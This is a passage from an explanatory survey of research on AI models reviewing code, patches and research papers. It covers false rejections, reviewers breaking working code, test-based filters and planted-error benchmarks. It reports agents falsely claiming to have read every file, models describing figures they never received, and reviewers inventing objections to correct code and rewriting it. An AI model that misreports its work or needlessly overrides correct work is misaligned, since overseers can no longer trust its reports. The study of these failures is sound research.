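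On the Java functions, GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, scored +0.41 for its own code and between +0.19 and +0.35 for code by the other seven models. The statistical test detected a preference for its own code, but the effect was negligible. The other seven judges showed no significant preference for their own code. For human-written code, GPT-4-turbo scored −0.47, and all eight judges had negative scores, averaging −0.37.

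Crupi and colleagues conclude that models overrate code written by models and underrate code written by people, perhaps because human code looks less natural to them. The scores can't establish this, because the researchers had dropped every task whose human-written solution failed its tests. All the remaining human functions counted as correct, so a judge's only possible error was to reject one, and its score could only be zero or negative. Much of the model-written code was faulty, so a judge could get a positive score there by wrongly accepting it. Over all the Java functions, GPT-4-turbo wrongly rejected 28% of the correct ones and wrongly accepted 50% of the faulty ones. With those error rates, it would score −0.28 on a set of correct functions and +0.50 on a set of faulty ones, whoever had written them.

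The false-rejection rates provide a better comparison. Every human function was correct, so the score of −0.47 means that GPT-4-turbo falsely rejected 47% of them. It falsely rejected 28% of all correct functions, including the human ones, so its rate for correct model-written functions must have been below 28%. This gap may not reflect a bias against human style, because the human functions covered every task, while the models probably wrote correct code mainly for the easier tasks, which are also easier to judge.

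All eight judges are now old, and even GPT-4-turbo's $d'$ on Java was only about 0.6, so its preferences may not carry over to a current reviewer. A better experiment would match correct functions by task and compare how often a model wrongly rejects its own code, another model's code and human code.

### Revising code that already works

If a model wrongly rejects code and then changes it, the result can be worse than a false alarm. Coding agents can break working code after a user complains about it, or even when asked only for a review.

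In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 medium and hard competition tasks. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The review prompt contained the task and the draft but didn't identify which model had written the draft. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return a final program, which could be the draft unchanged. Hidden tests checked the programs before and after review.

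| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Passed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

Self-review helped GPT-5.5, which fixed 21 of its 33 failing drafts. It could therefore catch many of its own mistakes, at least when it saw its code in a new session. However, Xiang and colleagues didn't compare reviewing a draft with solving the task again, which might also have worked for some of those tasks. Not every fix involved the program's logic. Claude fixed one GPT-5.5 draft by removing formatting marks that had prevented the testing software from reading it.

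When Claude reviewed its own work, it fixed three of its ten failing drafts but broke three working ones, for no overall gain. GPT-5.5 also fixed only three of Claude's failing drafts, and it broke 13 working ones. In one of these, it replaced a sound method for finding medians with one that failed the tests. GPT-5.5 also broke some of its own working drafts, for instance by deleting a check that protected an unusual case.

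Whether such a review pays off depends on the quality of the drafts as well as on the reviewer. If a share $p$ of drafts already pass, and the reviewer fixes a share $f$ of the failing drafts and breaks a share $b$ of the passing ones, the pass rate changes by

$$(1-p)f - pb$$

For GPT-5.5 reviewing itself, $p$ was 72%, $f$ was 64% and $b$ was 7%, which gives a gain of about 13 percentage points. With the same $f$ and $b$, the gain would disappear once about 90% of the drafts passed, and 91% of Claude's drafts already did. So as models write better code, a reviewer has to break a smaller share of it to avoid doing net harm. The fix rate is also likely to fall, because the easy mistakes disappear first.

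The review prompt may have encouraged unnecessary changes, because the reviewer had to look for bugs and inefficiencies and always reply with a program. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the reviewer should first decide whether to intervene. A team could also keep the original and treat the revision as a proposal.

Farrag cites Kim's *Understanding Regression in Code Self-Refinement* (2026) as evidence that models can break passing programs when they refine their own code without running it. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* reports that Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its output, improves readability but doesn't reliably make programs more correct.

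The damage is sometimes small. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes a tool that speeds up programs only after they have passed the available tests. Its changes reduced the share of programs that passed a further set of hidden tests by no more than half a percent. But tests of behavior can miss other kinds of harm. In another experiment from the review, GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure programs to improve them, and after five rounds critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%.

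*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compared Self-Refine with Self-Debug, which gives the model the results of running its code. Seven models each revised the same drafts with both methods on three sets of Python tasks. Self-Refine made the programs less correct in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and task set, by up to 8.07 percentage points, and improved them in only four. Self-Debug improved them in 16 combinations, by up to 9.57 points, and made no difference in the other five. Self-Debug rarely broke a program that was already correct.

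## Letting tests decide whether an objection is right

Models that saw the results of running their code revised it more successfully than models that only criticized it. Running the code can also settle a dispute over a verdict, because most objections to a function imply that it gives the wrong output for some input.

### From an objection to a test

A checkable objection consists of an input the requirement allows, the required output for that input, and the output the code actually gives. If the two outputs differ, the objection is right. The first objection below is about the faulty `gcd`, and the other two are about the working one.

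| Objection | Input | Required output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The second number never shrinks, so the function never finishes." | `gcd(35, 21)` | 7 | none, because Python stops with an error |
| "The function fails when the first number is smaller." | `gcd(21, 35)` | 7 | 7 |
| "The function gives wrong results for negative numbers." | `gcd(4, -6)` | none, because the requirement covers only positive numbers | −2 |

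The first objection is valid, and the reviewer invented the second. Written as a Python test, the second becomes `assert gcd(21, 35) == 7`, which raises an error only if the two sides differ, and they don't. The reviewer might have had other inputs in mind, so a few more pairs are worth trying, since a single wrong output would prove the function faulty. Passing these tests wouldn't prove that it always works.

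The third objection describes the function's behavior accurately, but the requirement says nothing about negative numbers. Running the code can't show this, because it produces only the actual output. Someone has to take the other two parts from the requirement, which can itself be wrong. Farrag points out that the MBPP task about factorials gives 4 as the answer for an input of 5. The factorial of 4 is 24, which isn't divisible by 5.

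Reviewers often don't give an input on which the code fails, as in many of the "logic error" objections that Jin and Chen collected. Jin and Chen suggest making the reviewer cite the part of the requirement that the code breaks and give a failing input, but they didn't test this.

### Comparing the code with the proposed fix

When a reviewer gives no failing input but does propose a fix, software can look for an input on which the fix and the submitted program behave differently. Jin and Chen built a *fix-guided filter* on this idea:

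1. Leave the verdict alone if it is YES, or if it is NO without a fix.
2. Have a model write extra test inputs based on the requirement and its examples. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o.
3. Run the submitted program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on the extra inputs.
4. Keep or reverse the rejection according to the results.

| Case | Submitted program | Proposed fix | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
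| Equivalent | passes | passes, with the same outputs | Change the verdict to YES, because the fix was unnecessary. |
| Both fail | fails | fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the reviewer again, showing it the failed tests. Keep the NO if two rounds don't resolve the matter. |
| Fix fails | passes | fails | Change the verdict to YES, because the fix broke something. |
| Fix succeeds | fails | passes | Keep the NO, because the fix repaired a real fault. |

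In the invented exchange about the working `gcd`, the reviewer's version swapped the two numbers first but returns the same results as the original, so the filter would reverse the rejection. For the faulty `gcd`, the original fails the tests and the fix passes them, so the rejection stands.

A fix may also pass the tests but give different outputs on the extra inputs. In Farrag's rerun of the filter, such rejections stood.

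The rule for a failing fix is the least convincing of the four. A reviewer can notice a real bug and then write a faulty fix. If the tests miss the original bug but catch the faulty fix, the filter approves the original program despite its bug.

Jin and Chen reported a large improvement. The false-acceptance averages below are calculated from their results for the five models.

| Benchmark | False rejection before | False rejection after | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
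|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

Part of each change may be variation between runs. The filter can only turn a NO into a YES, so it can't lower the false acceptance rate, yet Gemini's rate on HumanEval fell from 7.8% to 6.4%. The "before" and "after" figures therefore probably come from separate sets of answers. The drop in false rejections is much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

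A more serious concern is that the filter used the benchmark's own tests, which a team reviewing new code wouldn't have. Farrag therefore reran it with several sets of tests on six newer reviewers and the audited Python programs. With the hidden tests, the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections. The fix behaved like the original in 39 of these and failed where the original didn't in the other 23. The false-rejection rate fell from 12.5% to 8.6%. However, the filter also cleared 11 faulty programs that reviewers had rightly rejected, which raised the false-acceptance rate from 0.8% to 1.2%.

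Using only the examples printed in the requirement as tests gave the same false-rejection rate, 8.6%, so the hidden tests were not essential and much of the benefit came from comparing the program with the fix. When Farrag dropped the rule for failing fixes, 10.0% of correct programs were still rejected, so that rule accounted for a little over a third of the improvement.

### When the fix and the "correct" program disagree

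In 117 of the 195 cases, the filter found an input on which the fix and the supposedly correct program behaved differently. Their outputs differed in 82 of these, and in the other 35 the supposedly correct program crashed or didn't finish, but the fix ran.

A difference in output shows that the two programs aren't equivalent, but not which one is right. Suppose the requirement is to halve an even whole number. The submitted program returns `int(n / 2)` and the reviewer's fix returns `n // 2`. They agree on the numbers a person would be likely to try. But `n / 2` produces a floating-point number, which is accurate to only about 16 digits, so for 100000000000000002 the submitted program returns 50000000000000000, while the fix returns the correct answer, 50000000000000001.

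Farrag checked the 82 cases with different outputs against the written requirements. In 64 of them, the requirement allowed the input. The requirement supported the fix's output in 57 of these and the "correct" program's output in only two. Typical inputs were very large integers, negative or fractional numbers, text with unusual characters and lists with repeated values. Most of the 35 crashes and timeouts also happened on allowed inputs. Benchmark authors tend to choose ordinary examples, so their solutions can contain faults that nobody notices until another program gives a different answer.

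Only 58 of the 195 rejections concerned programs in which Farrag's later checks did not establish a defect. The filter reversed 30 of these, or 52%, which is better than its overall rate of 32%. But the other 32 reversals must have cleared programs with a known defect. More than half of the reversals that counted as successes under the benchmark's labels were therefore mistakes.

The extra inputs also have to be valid. For QuixBugs programs that work on graphs, the generated inputs had the wrong format. At least five reversals depended on these inputs, some because the fix and the original produced the same result on an input that neither could handle properly.

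Patches, which are proposed changes to existing code, can also be mislabeled. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes research in which generated tests exposed errors in patches that people had accepted as correct. It also reports that when five professional developers assessed each of 189 patches, all five agreed on only 62.4%, so reading a patch doesn't always settle whether it is correct.

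*CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that scores each objection before and after edits to the code. If the objection is that a check is missing, its score should fall when an edit adds the check and stay the same after an unrelated edit. The trained system told faulty code from its repaired version in 77% of matched pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is still a model's estimate, so it is weaker evidence than an input that makes the code fail.

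### What happens when someone applies the fix

When Farrag's reviewers rightly rejected a faulty program, their fix passed the task's tests in 93.1% of 3,643 reviews. The rate was 98.0% on tasks where the only tests were MBPP's three assertions, 91.5% with HumanEval+ and 68.0% with MBPP+. The tasks also differed, so stronger tests may not explain the whole gap, but some of the fixes that passed are probably still wrong.

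Fixes to programs labeled correct were riskier. Of 406 such fixes, 50 failed the tests and 21 did not run, together 17.5% (95% interval 9.9% to 25.0%). The 21 had changed the function's name or return type, or required a package that wasn't installed. A developer would probably notice these quickly, but the 50 that ran and gave wrong results could do more damage.

Many of the programs labeled correct were faulty, and editing those often improved them. Excluding them raises the share of harmful fixes to 28.9% (35 of 121). By subtraction, only about 13% of the fixes to the faulty programs failed or didn't run. The 28.9% estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 14.1% to 43.7%, but it is high enough that a confident explanation alone is not a good reason to apply a fix.

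### Showing the results to the reviewer

A team can also run tests before the verdict and add the results to the prompt. Farrag inserted the requirement's examples, with the program's output for each, the expected output and whether the two matched. This lowered false rejections under the explain-and-fix prompt by 1.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.7). Among correct programs, 96 rejections became acceptances, but 57 acceptances became rejections. False acceptances also fell by half a percentage point. With the corrected labels, false rejections fell by only 0.4 points, which could be chance.

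The effect may be small because the examples rarely address the objection. A reviewer who believes that `gcd` fails when the first number is smaller learns nothing relevant from seeing that `gcd(35, 21)` returns 7. The result of `gcd(21, 35)` would show whether the objection is right, but whoever chooses the examples has to know about the objection to pick that input deliberately.

Telling a model only that the tests passed may help even less. Farrag cites *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which telling two model judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference to their judgments. Research on patch correctness usually concerns patches that already pass the available tests, so saying that they passed wouldn't help to separate good patches from bad ones. In the study by Shahriar and colleagues, however, claims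 about security checks shifted most reviewers.

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested what reviewers could do with much better evidence. They had GPT-5.4 write patches for reported problems in open-source Python projects, taken from SWE-bench, a collection that comes with official tests. Many of the patches looked sound but were incomplete. In one task, a Django lookup had to accept only True and False. The patch rejected anything that wasn't equal to one of them, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so 1 still got through.

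Six older or smaller models could accept a submission, reject it or mark it as uncertain. They first received an organized but unchecked summary of the changes, the requirements and possible omissions, and then the results of the official tests. The table covers 90 faulty and 32 acceptable submissions.

| Reviewer | Faulty rejected, unchecked summary | Acceptable rejected, unchecked summary | Faulty rejected, official results | Acceptable rejected, official results |
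|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

Five of the six reviewers made fewer errors of both kinds, and two judged every submission correctly. But the same official tests had determined which submissions counted as faulty, and the prompt told the reviewers to treat the test results as decisive. The reviewers therefore mainly had to read the answer from those results. Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as an upper bound, since a team reviewing new work has no such tests.

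Llama still rejected 10 of the 61 correct patches in another set, even though they had passed their tests and the results should have been easy to read. All five votes on one of these patches were for rejection. One vote included the statement that the tests had failed, citing as evidence the line reporting that they had passed. When a test result is clear, software can act on it without a model interpreting it.

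### Tests that a model writes

If nobody has written suitable tests, a model can write them, but it may get the requirement wrong. For example, it might write `assert gcd(12, 18) == 36`, using the least common multiple instead of the greatest common divisor. A correct function returns 6 and fails this test. Farrag cites *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) as evidence that models' own tests can reject correct programs in this way.

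The opposite error occurs when the same misunderstanding affects both the code and the test. A function that returns 36 would then pass, which would make the mistake look correct. A test written by a different model, or before the code exists, is less likely to contain the same error.

Weak tests can look better than they are when a model writes many versions of a program and keeps the first to pass, because that version may have passed by luck. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) cites earlier work in which this kind of overfitting limited the benefit of generating more programs.

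Guo and colleagues used a check to discard irrelevant tests. For each patch, a model wrote a test, and the software ran it on the code from before the patch. They kept the test only if it failed there because the requested behavior was missing. A test that already passes on the old code can't show that the patch added anything. In one successful example, the patch had to give uploaded files certain access permissions by default. The test failed on the old code, which gave different permissions, and passed after the patch.

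This check doesn't ensure that a test covers the whole requirement. Another generated test failed on the old code and passed on the patched code, but the patch still failed the official tests because it lacked other required behavior.

Overall, 82% of the patches that failed a generated test were faulty, but only 30% of those that passed were acceptable. About 30% of all submissions that changed any code were acceptable too, so unless the patches with usable tests were unusual, passing one test provided almost no evidence that a patch was acceptable. These percentages are rough because they come from about 20 patches at most. Still, it makes sense that a failure would be more informative, because a patch has to meet every part of the requirement and a test usually checks only one.

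Guo and colleagues also combined the generated tests with a check for basic coding errors and sent the unresolved cases to Llama 3.1 8B. This procedure rejected 76% of faulty submissions but also 66% of acceptable ones. Llama made 19 of the 21 false rejections, mostly because 85 of the 121 submissions reached it without a decisive test.

### Reviewers that can run code

A coding agent can write and run a test during the review, but it may run its own rewrite instead of the code under review. Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-6.2 Astra, the explain-and-fix prompt and permission to run Python. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which the agent issued commands, it ran only its own rewrite.

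Testing the rewrite was reasonable because the prompt asked for a fix, but a successful rewrite doesn't show whether the original was wrong. If an agent adds the unnecessary swap to `gcd` and finds that `gcd(21, 35)` returns 7, the swap looks like a successful repair. The submitted function also returns 7 for those numbers, so running it would show that there had been nothing to repair.

Every review in which the agent ran commands ended in a rejection, which suggests that it used them mostly to check a repair after deciding that the program was faulty. The agent rejected all 157 faulty programs and 26 of the 143 labeled correct, or 18.2%. The six reviewers without tools rejected an average of 8.8% of those 143 programs, though GPT-6 Luna, from the same company as the agent, rejected 16.8%. The model and the access to tools both changed, so Farrag's comparison can't show that running code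 made the agent stricter.

In a harder test, the reviewers could run code but were mostly too lenient. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches to review. The patches were for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All had passed the SWE-bench tests, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests from SWE-ABS, a separate project, and the researchers' own review of the labels. The models could read the whole project and write and run tests, but had no internet access. An effort setting controlled how much work they did before answering.

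| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted, out of 55 | Correct patches rejected, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 |

More effort helped all three models, although the evidence for Sonnet was weaker. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without any hidden reasoning, and six of those were wrong. Even at high effort, the typical review ran tests only once or twice.

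These patches were hard to judge because one set of tests had already missed their faults, so the acceptance rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary faulty code. Such patches are not rare, though. Shen and colleagues report that 18.6% of 14,446 patches that passed the original SWE-bench tests failed the stronger ones.

Opus may sometimes have judged a patch from memory. Given only the problem descriptions, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, excluding lines that already appeared in the descriptions. When its memory of a fix seemed to decide the review, it accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% otherwise. Harder patches might explain this difference, but relying on a remembered fix may also make a reviewer less likely to test the code.

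Some of the accepted patches may be mislabeled as wrong. The SWE-ABS team derived the stronger tests from the official fixes, which can include behavior that nobody asked for. Shen and colleagues had Opus compare the tests with the original problem descriptions. It classified the tested behavior as clearly required for only 6 of the 55 patches, not required for 32, and unclear for 14. The remaining three had no failing test to compare. No person checked these classifications, but if they are roughly right, many of the disagreements were about what the code should output, which running it can't determine.

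## Reviewing documents

Nobody can run a report or a research paper as they would run a program. A reviewer can still check much of it against something firmer than an opinion, depending on what might be wrong:

| What might be wrong | Example | What a reviewer can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | A paper credits a method to the wrong people. | The cited source or the original data |
| Internal consistency | The abstract gives an accuracy of 84.8%, and a table gives 81.8%. | Another passage or a calculation |
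| An omission | A study doesn't say which participants it excluded. | A list, made separately, of what the document should contain |
| A judgment | A paper calls a small improvement important. | Other people's judgments |

A reviewer may also miss an error of any kind because it didn't read the whole document.

### Known errors in research papers

Most of the evidence comes from studies that planted errors in research papers, as Song did in tutorials and presentation scripts. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 reviewers on recent astrophysics and machine-learning papers with 357 planted errors in total. One reviewer was the team's own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with software checks. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors in total. *Benchmarking Agentic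 Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight fields. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used five of their own papers.

Two other studies used real mistakes. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on 29 mathematical errors from SPOT. The table gives the best result from each study, newest first. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

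| Study | Known errors | Best reviewer | Recall | Flags counted as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Litvak | 100 planted | GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | – |
| Nguyen and colleagues | planted, eight fields | OpenAIReview, using GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | – |
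| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real | Paper Assistant Tool, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | – |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted | a checker built on GPT-5 | 60.0% | 16.8% |
| Son and colleagues | 91 real | o3 | 21.1% | 93.9% |

Reviewers improved less than the two SPOT results, 21.1% and 89.7%, suggest. Jayaram and colleagues kept only mathematical errors, and o3 was also better at finding these. Over four runs, it found 62.6% of SPOT's errors in equations and proofs at least once. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of the 29 errors with a single request. The Paper Assistant Tool found more by dividing each paper into segments and using more computation on the difficult ones.

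The 93.9% is probably too high. Son and colleagues counted a flag as false whenever it didn't match an error on their list, which has about one error per paper. They thought models were very unlikely to be finding real errors missing from the list. But the checker that Bianchi and colleagues built flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of 2,500 published AI papers. When the researchers examined 316 of its flags, they confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%, though most of the mistakes were minor. Some of the o3 flags counted as false may therefore have been correct, as were some rejections of programs labeled correct.

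The share of errors a review finds depends heavily on both the model and the prompt. When Zubeldia and colleagues used a one-sentence prompt to ask for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With 978 lines of instructions, Claude's recall rose to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3%, while GPT-5.5's hardly changed. On the machine-learning papers, the long prompt raised GPT-5.5's recall from 63.9% to 81.1% and reduced its flags on unaltered copies from 131 to 69. The instructions probably helped the model tell real errors from sound passages, because a lower threshold for flagging would have increased the flags on unaltered copies too.

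Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. The researchers counted 30% of them as false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. They used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which were false, and this may have favored Skepthical.

Different models miss different errors. In Litvak's study, running the same model three times found no additional errors, but all the systems together found 93 of the 100. Pooling their comments also collects every system's false alarms. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments and found 71 of the errors, and Litvak didn't check whether its other comments were right.

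*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 973 mostly Chinese financial documents containing 4,123 planted errors. Some errors took financial reasoning to find, such as a growth figure that contradicted a later table. GPT-4o, the best of the older models tested, found 57% of these, and human reviewers found 44%. But only 28% of GPT-4o's flags of this kind were right, compared with 85% of the human reviewers'. GPT-4o had also generated the errors, which may have made them easier for it to find.

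### Checking sources, numbers and other passages

A reviewer has to open the source to check a citation properly. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 18% of citation errors from the paper alone, while Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 47%. In machine learning, the figures were 58% and 53%. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned more of that literature. The coding agent Claude Code could also have retrieved the astrophysics sources, but its logs show that it never did.

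After opening a source, a reviewer must still decide whether it supports the claim, which is harder. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on citations in court opinions. When a citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong passage, the models caught only 37% to 61% of the errors. Broken references are much easier to find. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that found 67 of 68 planted broken citations and cross-references without a false alarm. Its broader checks were far less reliable. A model that judged 379 of the findings confirmed only 14% and labeled 60% false.

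*PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) tested a way to check the numbers in papers written by AI agents. The agents attached a few lines of code to each number that calculated it from the raw data. Software then reran the code and compared the result with the printed number. In a sample of 300 numbers that agents had added or changed, people found 16 errors. Recalculation caught 14 of them but also flagged 27 correct numbers.

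It missed the other two because the code calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one case, the text gave the number of data series as 14 and the code also counted 14, but two were variants of others, so there were only 12. Searching the data for a matching value caught only three of the 16 errors, partly because a large collection often contains some value close to a wrong number.

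No planted errors remained when the software ran the recalculation automatically after every edit. When the main writing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could choose whether to run it, about as many errors remained as with no check.

Checking consistency needs no outside source, but the reviewer has to connect passages that may be many pages apart. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) cites research that found this hard for people too. In the financial study, F1 fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from about 2,500 to 50,000 words. OpenAIReview, one of the systems that Nguyen and colleagues tested, reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. It found 68.4% of the planted reasoning errors, compared with 36.8% when a model received the whole paper in a single prompt.

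A direct instruction can also help. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models on 145 planted contradictions. Telling the models to compare claims with the results, tables and figures raised recall from 12.1% to 22.2%.

### Finding what is missing

In Litvak's study, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. To create one of them, Litvak deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, experimental manipulations and exclusions. Nothing left in the paper was false, but readers could no longer rule out that the researchers had reported only their favorable results. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, in which models had trouble identifying deleted passages even when they were given both the original and the edited document.

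Reviewers can't reliably find what a document omits by checking only what it contains. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example of lawyers who check every citation in a legal memo and might catch 99% of the invented cases, yet still miss a decisive real case that the memo never mentions. To find it, they would have to search the law independently. The equivalent for a psychology paper is to check it against a list of what such papers should disclose.

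### Scores for academic papers

A reviewer's score reflects errors and omissions as well as judgments about originality and importance. *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* (Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, 2025) compared human scores for 400 papers with scores from three small, older models. The papers were submissions to two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, which had accepted half of them.

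The researchers conclude that the models' scores varied less than human scores. At ICLR, the standard deviation was 1.33 for people and between 0.83 and 1.11 for the models. At NeurIPS, however, it was 0.97 for people and higher for two of the models. Each paper's human score is an average over several reviewers, which usually narrows the spread, so individual reviewers' scores probably varied more.

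Human scores differed significantly between accepted and rejected papers in all eight combinations of conference and year, but the models' scores did so in only nine of 24 comparisons. Part of this gap is expected, because conferences use the human scores to decide which papers to accept.

Bonifazi and colleagues also told the models to recommend rejection and give a low score. GPT-4o mini's average score for ICLR papers fell from 5.54 to 4.03, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 4.48 to 3.10. The models were following an instruction, so the drop doesn't show that anything misled them about the papers. But someone who sees only the score can't tell how much of it comes from the prompt.

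The two models in Alharbi's study scored papers too high. Human scores averaged 3.4 for papers that reviewers clearly wanted to reject and 6.8 for papers they clearly wanted to accept, but the models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group.

Newer models may notice errors without lowering the score much. Nguyen and Bagci planted five wrong numbers in each of 60 papers and had three Claude 5.5 models review them. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For Haiku and Sonnet, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper. Removing the experiments and every table lowered Opus's score by only about six points and did not lower Haiku's at all.

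A model's comments on a paper may be more useful than its score. When Nguyen and colleagues paired papers from opposite ends of the quality range, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. But the papers were from 2021 and 2022, so the model's training data may have included information about which ones became influential.

A count of flaws doesn't measure a paper's value. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a well-executed paper that a model rated highly but the conference rejected. One reviewer called its contribution "arguably trivial". The same model gave low scores to papers with real weaknesses. Human reviewers had noticed those weaknesses too, but accepted the papers because their contributions outweighed the flaws.

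### Reviews that leave out part of the material

In Alharbi's study, half of the reviews based only on a paper's text described figures that the model never received. AI agents that open files themselves can also give a false impression of what they have read.

Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five tasks that required reading a whole collection of files. In one, the model had to check 240 mathematical proofs before approval. In another, it had to turn a software team's records into a work plan. The other three were reviews of code and infrastructure. Each collection fit in the model's input.

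To measure coverage, the researchers identified lines that appeared in only one file and counted a file as opened if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. These two kinds of misleading report made up 59% of Claude Opus 5's incomplete reviews and 96% of GPT-5.6-luna's. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so the rates may be lower for ordinary reviews.

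Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Requiring six of the models to delegate part of the work to other agents improved coverage. Misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, based on the published counts. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%.

An agent can read the relevant lines and still miss the defect. Agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full. In a separate test with a single faulty proof, some runs restated the wrong step in its correct form and then approved the proof. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file.

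A log of the files an agent opened is better evidence of what it covered than the agent's summary, although you can't tell from the log how carefully it read them.

### Turning a report into claims

Suppose a manager asks a model whether this invented passage is correct:

> Support tickets fell from 480 in March to 408 in April, a drop of 18%, because of our new help page. The supplier's study found the same effect. We should add the page for every product.

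A single yes or no would cover five different claims. The manager could instead ask the model to list them, say how to check each one and quote the evidence it finds:

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets fell from 480 to 408. | Count them in the ticket records. | Correct |
| This is a drop of 18%. | Calculate (480 − 408) / 480. | Wrong: the drop is 15%, and the writer divided by 408. |
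| The supplier's study found the same effect. | Open the study. | Misleading: it covers only customers who read the page. |
| The help page caused the drop. | Look at products without the page. | Doubtful: their tickets fell by 14%. |
| Every product should have the page. | No direct check | The manager has to decide. |

The manager can repeat the first four checks without trusting the model's verdict. Going through the passage one sentence at a time also makes it easier to see whether the model skipped a claim.

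None of these checks would reveal that phone calls to the support team rose by 90 in April, because the report doesn't mention phone calls. Before reading the report, the manager could list all the ways customers ask for help, and would then be more likely to notice that phone calls are missing. Even with the phone figures, someone has to decide whether the help page is worth its cost.

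## Using model review to approve or block changes

A gate is a step in a software pipeline that lets a change through or blocks it. When a model's verdict controls the gate, the team needs to know how often its rejections and approvals are wrong. That depends on how many of the incoming changes are correct, as well as on the reviewer's error rates. If nearly all the changes it reviews are correct, a reviewer that rejects only 6% of correct changes can still be wrong in most of its rejections.

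### What a rejection is worth

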